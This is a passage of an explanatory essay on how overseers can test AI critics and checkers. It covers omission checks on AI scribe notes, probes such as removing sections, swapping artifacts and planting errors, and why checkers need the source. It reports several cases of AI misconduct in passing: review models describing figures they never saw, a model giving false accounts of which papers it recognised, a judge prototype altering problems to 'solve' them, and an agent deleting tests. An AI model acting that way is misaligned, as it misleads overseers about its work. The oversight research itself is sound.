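coverage = important facts that the summary includes ÷ all important facts in the artifact

A checker can calculate support by looking for each of the summary's claims in the artifact. To calculate coverage, it has to start from the artifact and decide which facts are important.

Medical notes provide the most detailed evidence on whether checkers can verify claims that something is missing. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record, so the transcript is the artifact and the note summarizes it. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. The largest group of failures was missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication.

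### Checkers of clinical notes

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues at Composo, a company that uses AI models to evaluate other AI systems, published a companion study of the checkers, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took notes that they had repaired to be complete and made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. The checker received the transcript and a note.

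The study compared eight checker designs, which differed in three ways. The checker looked either for support alone or for both support and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. The table shows four of the designs. The two middle columns give the chance that the checker rated a flawed note below its intact copy, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show how often it flagged a single note.

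| Design | Added or altered facts | Omitted facts | Flagged, with an omission | Flagged, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

A checker that looks only for support doesn't test for missing facts, so 0.50 is unsurprising. More importantly, asking it about completeness helped little. With yes/no answers, the checker flagged four times as many notes with omissions, but it also flagged nearly four times as many intact ones, so it was not much better at telling them apart.

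Rewording the instructions, combining several answers and having software optimise the prompt didn't solve the problem either. A larger reasoning budget helped somewhat, raising one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in a held-out subset.

These results come mainly from one family of GPT models. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the completeness prompts to a Gemini model, it caught about 20% of the notes with omissions and flagged at most 3.6% of intact ones. It did far better than the GPT-based designs but, like them, was much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in checkers that judged whether medical chatbots' answers were complete, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on one dataset and 0.50 to 0.66 on another.

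### Listing the facts before reading the summary

Two methods in the clinical study worked better, and both replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions of the form "Is this fact in the note?"

One method is a pipeline in which a model first lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. A second step removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. The checker then looks for each fact in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The other method is a single prompt, written by an optimiser, that tells the model to make the list and then check it. This method worked only when the model had a large reasoning budget.

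The table compares them with the best of the eight designs, on the constructed notes and on 261 real notes from the commercial scribes.

| Method | Constructed: omissions caught | Constructed: false alarms | Real: omissions caught | Real: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

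On real notes, both methods caught more but also raised many more false alarms, partly because real notes leave out many facts that a strict list includes. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the real notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. To set such a threshold, an overseer would need a set of notes of the same kind that someone had already identified as complete.

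The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a note has no serious omission. If 20% of notes have one and the pipeline performs as it did on the constructed notes, about 16% of the notes it doesn't flag will still have a serious omission.

With one note per consultation, the single prompt costs about $0.05 a note and the pipeline $0.45. The pipeline names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, so a clinician can check it in seconds. The single prompt returns only a score, so the clinician has to compare the whole note with the transcript.

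How the checker uses the list matters as much as having the list. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary checker the list but still asked for one overall score, it reached 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 for a simpler version of the pipeline that checked each fact separately. Averaging the separate results also loses information. One missing fact among about 38 lowers the average by less than three points, even if that fact is a dangerous allergy. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of omissions in the held-out notes, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

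The list itself can be too long. A cruder method with about 62 facts per consultation flagged nearly 99% of intact notes, since no real note includes everything. The list can also be too short. Chen and colleagues found that models are worse at writing out a complete set than at judging its members one by one. Given 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", a 72-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.77 when judging each word and 0.48 when listing all the words that fit. Reasoning closed this gap for GPT-5.1, but no such simple rule determines what matters in a consultation. Even so, in a blind test, the clinical lists that passed an automatic review recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations.

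Both methods mostly failed when the note omitted a fact from its proper place but mentioned it somewhere else. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a clinician looking for examination findings might not see it, although one could argue that nothing is missing from these notes. Checking each section against its own list might help, though Fox and colleagues have not tested this.

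An overseer who uses the pipeline still needs a separate checker for support, because an invented fact doesn't reduce coverage. Ranking notes by the share of listed facts they contained distinguished notes with added or altered facts from intact ones only 66% of the time, compared with 94% for the best ordinary checker.

For the agent that deleted three tests, the list should come from the log and include every deleted file, failed command and change to a test. Software can extract much of this without a language model.

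Finding what an artifact lacks requires a list of expected items from outside it, such as a journal's reporting requirements. A list drawn from the artifact would omit whatever is missing, just as no list of the paper's contents could include the preregistration details after Litvak deleted them. If the outside list supplies a specific question, such as "Does the paper state that it reports all measures?", a model is more likely to answer it correctly than to think of it unprompted.

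### Asking where the critic looked

An overseer can require a critic that claims something is missing to say what it is, where it should be, and which parts of the artifact the critic searched. Instead of "No input validation," the critic would write "I read all 14 files in the upload folder and found no check that rows are numeric." The overseer's software can compare this with the log of files the critic opened. If the critic opened only nine of the 14, it hasn't proven that the check is missing.

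*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a paper on systems of several AI agents, describes a strict method for checking claims of absence against event logs. A program accepts that something is absent only if the checker has covered every page of the record and returned a negative result for each. A single positive result blocks the conclusion, and an incomplete search leaves the matter unknown. Even a complete search covers only what the log recorded. If an agent sent a message through a channel that the log doesn't capture, the claim "The agent never informed the user" may be false even though every page supports it.

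Searching page by page takes more compute than retrieving ten passages, but one pass can check all of a critique's absence claims together. Page-by-page search can also produce false matches. If the checker wrongly reports a match on 2% of pages, a 40-page paper has a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A person can easily correct these errors by reading the passage each one points to.

The overseer can also ask someone to refute the claim by finding the supposedly missing item in the artifact. Authors are well placed to do this, since they know the artifact and want to defend it. If a paper's author can't point to a baseline, there probably isn't one. If the author quotes a passage, a program can confirm that it appears in the paper, and the overseer only has to judge whether it answers the objection. For instance, a sentence that mentions earlier methods doesn't answer it if the paper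 reports no results for them.

This takes up the author's time, especially if the critic makes many careless absence claims. A second model can look for the passage first, or instead of the author when the author is unavailable. The request should allow the answer "none found", and any passage the model quotes needs the same check as one the author quotes.

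## Changing the artifact to see whether the assessment changes

Comparing a critique with its artifact mainly tests whether the artifact supports the critique. To test whether the critique depends on the artifact, an overseer can change the critic's input, rerun the critic and compare the two critiques. This takes computing time but little expertise in the subject, because the overseer already knows what changed.

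### Asking again

The simplest probe changes nothing. Researchers developed it to catch invented facts in answers written without a source document. SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, has a model answer the same question several times and checks whether the other answers back up each sentence of the first. A model that knows a fact should repeat it, while invented details should vary. Semantic entropy, from the same year, groups the answers by meaning and computes

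H = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ,

where pₘ is the share of answers with meaning m. Ten answers with one meaning give H = 0, and an even split between two meanings gives H = ln 2, or about 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

A comment that appears in only one of ten critiques is suspect, but one that appears in all ten may also be ungrounded, because a critic can invent the same problem each time. For example, a critic that warns about blank rows whenever it is given an averaging function will do so in every run, even if the function handles blank rows correctly.

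Current critics are fairly repeatable. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026. Each model reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Ten identical scores is a strict test, since a model that returned a paper's usual score 94.5% of the time would pass it for only about 57% of papers. All ten scores were within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of the papers, though Voss considers the lack of exact agreement a serious failure.

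An AI critic's scores can be repeatable and still be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, using the conference's scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6 gave 82% of the main sample a 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released seven months later, gave only 12% a 3 or 4. When Guo repeated the reviews, only one paper per model crossed the line between 2 and 3. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the shares were 62% and 10%, and all 95 papers that crossed that line between versions scored lower with Opus 5.5. The two versions ranked papers similarly, so much of the gap reflects a difference in strictness. An editor who ran only one version, even ten times, would get a stable answer but wouldn't learn that the other version gave a different one.

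Repeating an assessment also doesn't remove bias. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Opus 4.6 graded the same 15 handwritten university exams twice, about a week apart. The grades correlated at 0.96 and no exam crossed a grade boundary, but the model graded more generously than the human grader both times. Averaging more runs wouldn't fix this. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found, with the older GPT-4o-mini, that extra runs reduce noise "without moving where the scores sit". A critic can also be perfectly consistent by giving every artifact the same verdict. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on some decisions partly because it failed every submission.

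Asking several different models helps less than one might expect. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared panels of up to eight AI reviewers with human reviewers on 1,404 conference submissions. The AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the humans, and eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4–3.0 humans. Even pooled, they missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans raised. The effect of correlation is easy to calculate. If n equally good scores have errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth

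n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. At ρ = 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6.

Repeated runs are more useful as a baseline for the other probes, since a comment may disappear by chance when the artifact changes. Suppose a comment appears in eight of ten critiques of the original and in one of ten critiques of the changed version. If the change had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur about 0.3% of the time. For a drop from eight to five, the figure is about 17%, so that drop is only weak evidence that the change had an effect.

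The prompt has to stay the same too. When Guo deleted one sentence that told the model not to inflate or deflate its scores, the share of papers rated 3 or 4 rose by 8 to 21 percentage points.

### Removing part of the artifact

If the overseer deletes a paper's results section, the critic should stop commenting on the results and report that the section is missing. Any comment about the results that remains must have come from another passage, the model's memory or a guess. The mirage score applies the same idea to whole images.

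*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) ran a removal probe on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The critics were two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. They received each paper once with its figures and once as text only. The review form had a field for criticism of figures and tables, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if the figures were unavailable, but half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model had not received.

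Alharbi doesn't break this result down, and some of the descriptions may just repeat the text's account of the figures. But an overseer who reads such a description will probably assume that the critic examined the figure and found it matched the text.

Supplying the figures raised Qwen's average scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2, but both models found fewer of the errors that Alharbi had planted. Neither model reliably checked any visual claim against its figure. So the reviews depended on whether figures were present, but apparently very little on what the figures showed. The overseer therefore needs to look at which comments change, because a change in the score alone could have many causes.

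An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. Guo normally gave the models only the main text of each paper. When Guo restored the references and appendices, 67 of 68 ratings by three models stayed the same. Perhaps the appendices added nothing important, but the models also used a narrow range of ratings. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and two of the three models in this test had each given a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers.

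A removal probe also needs a control, because any deletion makes a paper shorter and may make it harder to follow. Guo tested whether admitting limitations lowers a paper's score. In 21 papers, he deleted either the statements about limitations or background text of the same length. Compared with deleting background text, deleting the limitations lowered the papers' estimated percentile ranks by 1.1 points on average for two GPT models and 1.4 points for Opus 5.5, and neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

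Claude models from Opus 5 on praised honest reporting of limitations in 50–67% of their reviews of the main sample, but this result indicates that the praise counted for little in the score. Checking whether the praise disappeared when the limitations were removed would show whether it was grounded.

The critic may also fill a gap from memory. Given only the titles, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and named the correct first author all 27 times it offered a name. If the model already knows a paper, deleting the results section may remove very little of the information available to it. New or unpublished artifacts avoid this problem.

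### Swapping in another artifact

To find generic comments, the overseer swaps in a different artifact of the same kind, keeps the request the same, and looks for comments, such as "needs more tests", that appear in both critiques.

AI critics tend to repeat themselves across artifacts. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470 when written by humans at ICLR and 0.646 when written by GPT-5.1. AI reviews of the same paper were more similar, at 0.882, so the AI reviews of different papers were not interchangeable. Some of the similarity may also come from a shared format and style, which is not evidence of whether the model read the paper.

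A matching test doesn't need a similarity measure. The overseer collects critiques of ten artifacts, removes titles and names, shuffles them, and asks a person or a second model to pair each critique with its artifact. If the critiques contain no information about their artifacts, the matcher can only guess. Each critique then has a one in ten chance of being paired correctly, so the matcher gets one pair right on average. The chance of exactly k correct pairs is close to 1 ÷ (e × k!) for small k, where e ≈ 2.718, which gives these figures.

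| Correct pairs out of ten | Chance of at least this many by guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

Four or more correct pairs are therefore good evidence that the critiques depend on their artifacts. The evidence is stronger when the artifacts are more alike. If one paper is about proteins and another about traffic, a critique written from the title alone will be easy to match. Matching is harder with ten papers on the same problem, and harder still with ten versions of one program. The overseer should also remove the summary at the start of most reviews, because it usually reveals which artifact is being reviewed.

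It's worth running the test again with critiques written from only the titles and abstracts. If the matcher does equally well with those, the first result is no evidence that the critic used the rest of the papers.

The same test works for single comments. A matcher who receives only "needs more tests" should pick the right function no more than one time in ten. But a comment can match its artifact and still be false. If the averaging function were the only one of the ten that read files, "Crashes on an empty file" would be easy to match to it, even though it handles empty files correctly.

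### Planting an error

An overseer can also put a known error into the artifact and see whether the critique reports it. A critic that reports a specific planted error almost certainly read the passage that contains it. For example, a critic could not guess from a paper's title that the abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results show 2.25.

That example comes from Alharbi, who planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left the contradicting evidence in place so that a careful reader could find every error. Another AI model judged whether each review identified where the error was and what was wrong, and it agreed with a human check in 92.1% of 63 cases. With an ordinary request for a review, the two reviewing models found 12.1% of the errors. Also telling them to cross-check numbers and claims raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary request, neither model noticed any of the reversed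 trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

Newer models do much better, but the results vary widely. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian article *Large language models outdid people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies*, reports on a preprint by Ruslan Rust and colleagues, who tested 15 models on clinical papers with known errors. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Opus 5.5 did best. The judges were two other Anthropic models, which might have been biased towards it, although they had to follow a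 fixed answer key.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers from astrophysics and machine learning. They gave the coding agent Claude Code either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a long set of instructions for checking a paper. With the same model and tools, it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors after the short request and 61.0% after the long instructions. The long instructions led it to write 21 Python scripts to check calculations, but after the short request it wrote none, though it could run code in both cases.

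The overseer also has to run the critic on an unaltered copy, because some critics complain about the statistics in every paper and would seem to have found any statistical flaw the overseer planted. The four models in Hamroun's study also reviewed the unaltered articles, and recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. The rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Articles in leading journals can have real flaws, so a harsh review isn't necessarily wrong. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for all 200 articles gives an editor no information about any of them.

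Clean copies also help distinguish errors that a critic misses from errors that it invents. Zubeldia and colleagues counted how many of the flags raised on clean copies were clearly false. The table shows some of their results for machine-learning papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, checks numbers with code and retrieves cited papers.

| Critic | Planted errors found | Flags on clean copies that were false |
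|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 63.9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 81.1% | 13% |
| Skepthical | 76.7% | 4.0% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of false flags, so an overseer who checked only for those would have ranked it first, even though it missed eight of every nine planted errors. Among the stronger systems, 67% of flags about mathematics in machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues across both fields.

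A checker can catch an invented error by comparing the critic's claim with the artifact. Checking claims won't reveal an error the critic missed, because the critique doesn't mention it. An invented error can get good work rejected or waste its author's time, while a missed one lets a fault through. Missing an error doesn't make a critique ungrounded, because the critic may have read the passage and failed to see the problem.

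Planting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of a critic's detection rate. If the critic finds 12 out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The errors should also resemble the faults that worry the overseer. The strongest systems in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues found 57–73% of subtle errors, such as a changed sign in a minor term, and did better on blatant ones.

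### Changing only the wording or layout

A critic's assessment should respond to changes in an artifact's content but stay much the same when only the wording changes. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite ICLR 2026 papers in different styles. The researchers measured whether the rewrites stayed factually consistent with the originals. They also had each AI reviewer assess ten papers ten times to measure how much its scores vary when the paper stays the same. According to Guo, the study found that more confident phrasing raised the scores.

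The same effect can occur when the artifact is itself a critique. Guo removed the scores from critiques by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate each paper from the critique alone. The share of papers it rated 3 or 4 was 35 points lower with Opus 5.5's critiques than with Opus 4.6's. Another model then rewrote the critiques to remove words such as "serious" and "excellent" while keeping every technical point, and the gap shrank to 24 points. So nearly a third of the gap seems to have come from tone, unless the rewriting also lost some substance.

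*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested AI measures of how good a review is. Many changed when only the review's wording changed, and the result was mostly the same with a different model as judge. The most stable measures tended to concern concrete content. This suggests asking a critic narrow questions, such as whether the paper reports a comparison with earlier methods, before asking for an overall judgement.

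Changing the layout also tests the software that delivers the artifact. If a critique changes substantially when the overseer submits a paper as plain text instead of a PDF, the parser may have lost part of one version.

Passing this probe means little if the critic fails to respond to real changes. Alharbi also varied author affiliations, which should not affect a review. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no affiliations, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones. These similar scores are weak evidence of fairness, because the two models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including one that human reviewers had given an average of 3.4. A critic that gives everything about a 7 will pass any test of wording, so it makes sense to combine this probe with planted errors.

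### Questioning the critic

The overseer can also leave the artifact unchanged and ask the critic about details that its critique implies it read. If a critic writes that the error bars in Figure 3 overlap, it should be able to say what the vertical axis measures and how many bars there are. Unlike random questions about the artifact, which test whether it arrived, these test whether the critic had access to the evidence for a particular comment.

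The overseer should choose details that the critique doesn't mention and that would be hard to guess. As with random questions, the critic has to answer without reopening the file. An overseer without time to look up the answers can have software compare them with the artifact.

Asking a critic whether it read the appendix is a poor check, because models' statements about themselves are unreliable. In separate sessions, Guo asked Opus 4.6 whether it knew 39 papers from ICLR 2026, and it said it recognised none of them. In its reviews of the same papers, it said 11 times that it recognised the paper. It also claimed to recognise 19 ICLR 2027 submissions, all of which first appeared online months after the model's release. Asking a critic whether it is sure isn't much better, since it may withdraw a correct comment under pressure as readily as a false one.

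If a critic can't say what the figure's axis measures, it probably had no good basis for its comment about the error bars. A right answer is less informative than a wrong one because it shows only that the critic had access to the figure.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe is evidence only about the critic, prompt and kind of artifact tested. Given long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the citation errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers and 58% of those in machine-learning papers. The researchers think this is partly because models know the machine-learning literature better, and partly because more of the errors in those papers could be detected from general knowledge. An overseer who assumed that the result from one field held in the other would have been badly wrong. The large differences between Claude versions in Guo's study are a reason to repeat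 the probes whenever the provider replaces the model.

A failed probe also doesn't show that a particular critique is false. The two versions of Opus disagreed on the accept-or-reject decision for a large share of the papers. But when GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses they had listed for 30 papers against the text, it judged that the text supported 87% of those from Opus 4.6 and 83% of those from Opus 5.5, and contradicted 8% and 5%, respectively. These labels come from a single AI model, but they suggest that an editor could reasonably distrust both versions' verdicts and still send their comments to the authors.

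A critic that does poorly on a probe may still do better than the people who would otherwise review the work. Human reviewers found only about 27% of the errors in the clinical papers that Rust and colleagues used. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Where possible, an overseer should therefore test the human reviewers on the same planted errors.

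## What a model that checks a critic must be shown

Many general-purpose evaluation prompts contain only the user's request and the text under review. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured what a model checking a critique loses when it doesn't also receive the source.

The three researchers, from the company Hosho, ran a checker on seven public datasets with and without the source, using the same instructions and scoring each time. The texts it checked were mostly AI-written answers, summaries and translations, not critiques. But checking a critique is a very similar task, because a critique's accuracy also depends on a document outside it.

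In one case, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. Without the passages, the checker found no error in three runs. With them, it found that one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The checker needed the passages to detect the error because the answer sounded like honest caution.

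### The same checker with and without the source

The clearest comparison uses 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the checker flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

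Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.795 when it was given the documents, while no model scored above 0.587 without them. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, so an overseer on a budget should pay for the longer prompt before paying for a better model.

A checker without the source may also flag almost everything. In news summaries, Gemini flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the original article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and only 31% of the correct ones. Counting only the errors it caught would have made the checker look better without the article.

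The source doesn't always help this much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't use a source that long. On translations from English, it lowered the share of errors found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian.

Some of the study's other results depend on how a complaint is matched to a known error. In one set of answers, showing the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a small model did the matching, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a stricter rule based on quoted words. The comparison on 1,100 claims needed no matching, so it is stronger evidence.

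### Why a more capable checker cannot make up for a missing source

One version of the averaging function from the first section has the two lines that handle an empty file, and another version lacks them. The comment "The function crashes on an empty file" is false for the first version and true for the second, though its wording is the same.

A checker that receives only the comment accepts it with some probability a, which has to be the same for both versions. It is right with probability 1 − a when the function handles empty files and with probability a when it doesn't. If the two versions are equally common, its chance of being right is

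½(1 − a) + ½a = ½.

This holds for any value of a, so even a perfect reasoner would do no better than a coin toss. The result is a case of the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that processing a message can't add information about its origin.

A checker without the artifact can do somewhat better than chance, because some false claims contradict themselves or conflict with general knowledge. It may also remember a published paper from its training. A more capable model can use these clues better, but it can't recover a detail that neither the critique nor its own knowledge contains. The scores of the three models without the documents differed by only 0.022. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this plateau among three models doesn't establish a limit for all models.

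They also tried to strengthen the checker by having it look for contradictions within each answer. The share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

### Which material to supply, and in what form

Giving the checker the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. When Gemini checked AI answers to questions without a source, it made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer. The correct source reduced this to 7.5, while a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised it to 20.9. These counts are high partly because the researchers combined the complaints from three runs. With the wrong document, the checker also found 76% of the real errors, compared with 61% without a document, apparently because it complained about so much of the text. The delivery checks described earlier therefore matter as much for the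 checker as for the critic.

A reference answer can also make a checker less accurate. When the checker of news summaries received a correct, human-written summary along with the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The researchers attribute the drop to the checker treating accurate sentences as unsupported when the human summary didn't include them. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped.

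A critique is more like a summary in this respect, since two good reviews of the same paper can raise different points. A checker given a human review as a guide might reject sound comments that the human didn't make, though the study didn't test critiques.

The checker may not need the whole source. For 166 answers, the researchers compared several ways of supplying it.

| What the checker received | Errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
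|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The whole source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

The nearest sentences made up 11% of the source and kept 98% of the recall. The right sentences are probably much easier to find in a few retrieved passages than in a scientific paper, where the searches in the *Peerify* study often missed the right section. Checking a claim that something is missing still requires the whole artifact.

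Requiring citations takes little effort and gives the overseer something to look up, but the measured benefit is small. Only 33 of the 166 answers were free of errors, so the drop from 3.36 to 2.88 false complaints per error-free answer amounts to about 16 fewer false complaints in a single run.

Asking the checker to restate the source before judging lowered its balanced accuracy on long summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

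### When a system acts on the checker's complaints

When software has a model revise its text to address a checker's complaints, wrong complaints can make good text worse. Kumar and colleagues tested this using instructions with constraints that a program could verify, such as a word limit. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, and each model revised its own after feedback from Gemini. The researchers repeated the test with factual questions and arithmetic problems.

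| Feedback before one revision | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original text | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a checker without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only the instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From a checker with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A correct report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Here "source" means what the text had to respect: the instruction in the first task, background knowledge in the second and the problem statement in the third. In the first task, feedback from a checker that had not seen the instruction led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Over further rounds, the share of constraints met in a subset of 300 responses fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

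A checker that receives neither the request nor the constraints is an extreme case. In a follow-up test, the checker received the user's request without the constraints, as if they were in a separate document, and the share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. An overseer can easily make the same omission by giving a checker the paper and the critique but not the journal's instructions to reviewers.

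Supplying the source did not guarantee useful feedback. Even with the problem statement, Gemini's comments on arithmetic left the solutions slightly worse than before, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with the source improved the results on all three tasks. A checker's complaints are therefore worth testing on some known cases before software acts on them.

The researchers took their theory from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and it predicted the details poorly. They wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met their numerical targets, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Every attempt to use information theory to predict results for individual items failed. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The comparisons with and without the source deserve more trust than the theory because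 their results held across several datasets and models.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A checker that has to answer "supported" or "unsupported" is right half the time when it guesses. If it can determine the answer for 80% of claims and guesses on the rest, it will be right 90% of the time. One in nine of its correct verdicts will then be a lucky guess, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which ones.

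*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the reasons AI judges give for their choices. Seven judges each chose the better of two answers, one with a planted error, and explained why. When a judge chose correctly, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed whether the explanation identified the planted error. A general remark that one answer was "more accurate" didn't count, nor did a complaint about something else.

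Sonnet 4.6 accepted 622 of 700 explanations (89%). A person then reviewed all 78 it rejected and accepted 10. That left 68 correct choices, about one in ten, with a wrong or empty reason. The reviewer could see Sonnet's verdicts and may have been inclined to agree with them.

On a harder set of 245 items, the share of correct choices with a good explanation ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are based on very few explanations, so the plausible range for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 11% to 78%. They also leave out the judges' wrong choices. GPT-4o-mini gave a good explanation for 75% of its correct choices, but it chose correctly so rarely that its choice and explanation were both right for only about 20% of the items.

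A checker's explanation can also be ungrounded. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found reports of judges that misdescribed the answers they were assessing, invented flaws or changed the task. One prototype based on GPT-4o "solved" matching problems by altering them. An overseer who reads only the checker's report is in the same position as one who reads only the critique. The quotation search described earlier also works on the checker's report, which should pass it both for quotations from the critique and for quotations from the artifact.

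Even a checker with all the relevant material can approve bad work. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, gave four AI judges 142 medical outputs that physicians had identified as failures, each with the full case and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score.

The automated judges gave full marks to one of these outputs even though its final answer named the wrong diagnosis, after reasoning that mentioned signs of the correct one. The researchers attribute the high marks to fluent, well-organised reasoning. All four judges were small or older models, and current ones may make this mistake less often. It still seems wise to have the checker compare each claim with the artifact separately from the critic's argument for it.

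### Mistakes that the critic and the checker share

Even with the whole artifact, a checker can accept a false claim because it misreads the artifact the same way the critic did. The risk is most obvious when both are the same model, but using a different model doesn't remove it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge marked wrong answers as correct when it shared the mistake.

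Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

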